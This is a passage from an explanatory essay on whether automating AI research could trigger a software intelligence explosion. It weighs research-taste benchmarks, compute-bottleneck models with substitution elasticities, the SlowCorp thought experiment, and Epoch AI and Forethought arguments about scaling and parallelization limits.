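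TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic's 2026 benchmark TASTE comes closer by checking whether AI models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which research proposals are better. Agreement with people can show that an AI has caught up with human judgement, but not how far the AI has surpassed it. Lifland's argument depends on taste continuing to improve well past the human level.

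### What the measurement does to the forecast

To use their result in the AI Futures Model, Jaffe and Sherburn compare taste with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for general AI capability. Since December 2025, taste has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, it doubles about every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn replace his figure with theirs, the chance of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

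They didn't run it with Lifland's settings, but the effect would be larger. He and Kokotajlo both put the gap between researchers at about 4x, but Lifland's crossing speed is 2.3 and Kokotajlo's is 3. Lifland's settings therefore imply a doubling roughly every 10 points, and the benchmark's rate is more than twice as fast. If all of research taste improved at that rate, m would be well above β in his median case.

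However, taste on the same benchmark doubled only every 15.7 points before December 2025, which is slower than either forecaster assumes. So the case for a singularity depends on whether the faster rate since then, measured over less than a year on eight tasks, will continue. It's reasonable to raise m in response, as Lifland did after seeing the early results, but replacing his estimate with the benchmark's rate would put far too much weight on one short trend.

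Jaffe and Sherburn also put their rate into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate a range for how much progress speeds up when researchers get better. Software progress sustains itself over most of that range if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the budget still pays for human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, progress doesn't sustain itself anywhere in the range.

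## Would a shortage of compute stop it, as Epoch AI researchers argue?

Experiments take up part of the research budget because researchers can't tell whether a new training method works without running it, and that takes chips. Clever design lets them learn more from each run, but only up to a point, and as the easy ideas run out, they need more runs to find the next one. If a company's supply of chips stays fixed, extra AI researchers should speed up its research for a while and then stop helping.

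Tom Davidson thinks a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but he calls this the best objection to it. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he restates it with a formula that economists use for the output of factories and whole economies:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2.

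| ρ | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.5 | 4x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| −0.1 | 1,024x |
| 0 | No ceiling |

If ρ is −1, a company with unlimited superintelligent researchers would improve its software only twice as fast as it does now. If ρ is −0.1, the ceiling on that speedup is so high that it would hardly matter until late in an explosion. The dispute is therefore partly about the value of ρ, which nobody knows well. Davidson reports second-hand that economists' estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from just under 2x to about 100x. Lifland's 25x for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would fit under a ceiling of 32x, but the 250x for a superintelligent AI researcher requires ρ to be about −0.125 or closer to zero.

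The cap on progress also depends on the weight given to compute, which Davidson keeps at a half throughout. If that weight were two thirds, a ρ of −0.2 would limit progress to less than 8x.

Davidson expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The economic estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also tend to cover short periods, in which a factory with extra workers still has its old machines. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and the estimates move towards zero. Fast-thinking AIs might manage that reorganisation in weeks. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips.

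He also thinks a ceiling below 10x is implausible, given everything a company could do with abundant labour. That judgement relies on the same kind of guesswork as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, and he cites their forecast as support, so it adds little independent evidence.

### Erdil and Barnett's case

Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, don't share a single view on this. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland responded to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an issue of Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, with research playing a small part.

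The Epoch AI researchers estimate that public and private R&D together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. That is roughly a fifth of the growth in output per unit of labour, which averaged about 1.9% a year. Extra equipment and other capital account for about half. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most of AI's value may well come from outside research, but that research could still quickly lead to huge capabilities. Their reply works because R&D's share of past growth doesn't limit how fast one company can improve its own software. The history is more relevant to how companies will use their chips. If ordinary work earns more than research, a company has a reason to use its compute to serve customers instead of running experiments.

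The argument about compute is a much more serious challenge to Lifland's view. Earlier Epoch work had found a software explosion about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett think progress also needs data from experiments. Among software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both around three- to fourfold a year. To judge how much a shortage of experiments would slow progress, they use the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, estimated at 0.7.

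The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ below 1 means a negative ρ and therefore a ceiling. A σ of 0.7 gives a ρ of about −0.43 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 5x. Erdil and Barnett conclude that a software explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

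Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that experiments and data belong in the calculation, but still expected r, the returns to research effort, to stay well above the threshold of 1. Lifland has since become less confident. By December 2025, his median settings put the equivalent ratio at about 0.8, on the sceptics' side of the threshold. Erdil and Barnett's number is also uncertain, because they admit that they know of no good estimate for AI research. Manufacturing is a doubtful substitute because, as Davidson notes, a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model.

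Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that decades of better programming tools, and more recently AI coding assistants, had not produced an explosion in research. METR's November 2026 findings at Anthropic weaken that point, though researchers still dispute how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from extra compute.

Their remaining argument is that AI won't automate research before most other jobs. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. An AI that could do the rest could probably already do most ordinary jobs. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers work at computers. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the stronger argument here. They accept that AI research takes a broad range of skills, but still expect companies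 to automate it early because the incentives are strong, the data is easy to get and the work is mostly cognitive.

The two sides also disagree about GATE, Epoch's model of economic automation, which builds on an earlier model by Davidson. In Davidson's version, more efficient software feeds directly into further software research. In GATE, software research depends on how much of the world's output people invest in it, which makes takeoff slower. GATE's default settings also cap software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model.

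Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the 10,000x cap far too low. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho estimates that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, a rate that would reach the cap in four years. A cap that low would end an explosion early however much compute was available, but a cap of a trillion is also a guess. Neither Epoch nor Davidson claims that these models predict well once AI has automated nearly everything.

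### Better experiments instead of faster ones

Another version of the objection uses Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the steps that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease one such limit, the slow gathering of data from people. Their more general answer is again research taste, because choosing better experiments speeds up progress even if no step gets faster.

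The same answer explains how Lifland can accept a compute shortage and still expect an explosion. If better research taste counts as more labour, it goes into L and runs into the ceiling. His December 2025 model instead multiplies taste by the number of experiments, so compute limits how many experiments a company runs but not how much it learns from each. The ceiling then applies only to coding, where Lifland accepts it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), coding gains matter less and less as experiment compute runs short.

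Economists' estimates of ρ can't show whether Lifland is right to treat taste this way, because they measure what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers get smarter. Kokotajlo and Lifland point to the very high pay of top researchers at AI companies, which would be hard to explain if chips alone determined the speed of progress. That is decent evidence that taste is valuable among humans, but much weaker evidence about how far a superhuman AI could keep increasing what it learns from the same number of runs.

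### A company fifty times slower

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question without a formula. Greenblatt wrote most of the post and the estimates are his; Lifland helped with the writing. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, measured in years of running an H100, a widely used AI chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
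|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Nobody above today's median at a leading company | Today's mix | All world-class |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as humans. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, so it should make research at least 10 times as fast, and his best guess is around 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp barely faster, has to explain why extra labour stops helping at exactly the level companies have today.

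The workforce grows fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second to allow for crowding. If progress rises with headcount to the power of 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, each step multiplies progress by a little over 3.

Greenblatt's 20x is close to Lifland's 25x for a SAR. The two figures aren't fully independent, because the speed and number of AutomatedCorp's researchers come from *AI 2027*. But Greenblatt's own estimates of that speed and number are similar.

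Critics replied that SlowCorp would do badly because it would have over 600,000 chips per researcher during its one week, and nobody has methods for using that many. That has little to do with the value of labour. AI companies have adapted to roughly today's mix of labour and compute, so almost any sudden change would hurt them. A SlowCorp that had always worked this way would have automated far more of its testing and built training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much. The objection seems right, and it removes much of the support for the 10x, although AutomatedCorp would at least have 50 years to adapt.

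Greenblatt had considered a similar worry. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times the water hardly helps. He doubts that AI research is at a point where cutting an input does great harm but adding more does little good, because its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, without making either labour or compute useless.

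But the largest training runs have grown enormously too. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the largest run, they need more of those experiments, and the number hasn't grown with total compute. Davidson thinks it has fallen over the past ten years. He argues that near-frontier experiments can't be the bottleneck, because algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

That rules out the strictest version of the objection, but some ideas do seem to work only at large scale. Ho notes that training a model as small as GPT-2 on human feedback, or training it to reason, would plausibly have been a waste of time. An idea that works on a small model can also fail on a large one.

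A company could respond by aiming for smaller models. If it cut its largest run to a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many experiments near that size. It would then have to make up the lost factor of 1,000 through software, which would take three years at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, or about eight weeks with Greenblatt's 20x speedup. This only works if research on small models can find the improvements that matter, which the critics doubt.

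### What four companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution for AI research directly. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies greatly increased the amount they used per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 from the size of this shift. There is no ceiling at that value, so an explosion is at least possible.

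They then repeated the calculation with near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute and estimated σ at −0.10. Each operation had become cheaper, but the largest training runs had grown so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers couldn't do without such experiments. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

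Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they find implausible. When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but an explosion is still harder. With equal weights and fixed compute, r has to exceed 2 instead of 1.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a reported 2024 ratio for OpenAI to set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Both versions also treat all researchers as equally good, so neither tests Lifland's claim about taste.

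### Epoch's later arguments

In 2026, Ho turned from the compute that companies use for experiments to the compute they use for training. He draws on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ implies a gain of over 20,000x. Most of that gain comes from two changes whose value rises with scale. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones, which helped more as companies built bigger models.

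If so, Lifland's model probably overstates how much research contributes to software progress. He and his colleagues estimate β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, by matching past research effort to past software progress. If bigger training runs produced part of that progress, research produced less of it, and β should be higher. Kokotajlo and Lifland had listed a similar objection in April 2025. Their most relevant reply was that AI models keep improving at a fixed level of compute, but they conceded that some of this comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Ho notes that the usual figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

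The evidence for Ho's argument is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and AI researchers could perhaps keep improving data without bigger training runs. Ho's own estimate of tenfold yearly progress also counts against his argument, because many earlier calculations of r assumed only threefold.

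Ho still leans against an explosion, but he puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Davidson gives nearly the same outcome a 10% to 40% chance. Ho's estimate falls within that range, even though they disagree about how strong the bottleneck is.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) describes a limit that more chips alone wouldn't remove. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. AI research has the same problem, and a million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. How much they achieve depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If those tools keep up with the growth of the AI workforce, the limit makes no difference.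 If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve too slowly, research gets faster but doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, is more open to an explosion than Erdil and Barnett, and thinks automating R&D will probably still produce one. Citing the AI Futures Model, he also names research taste as a separate way for AI to speed up research. His argument is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts that rely on a growing number of AI researchers than for Lifland's. But even a researcher with excellent taste often has to wait for one experiment to finish before choosing the next.
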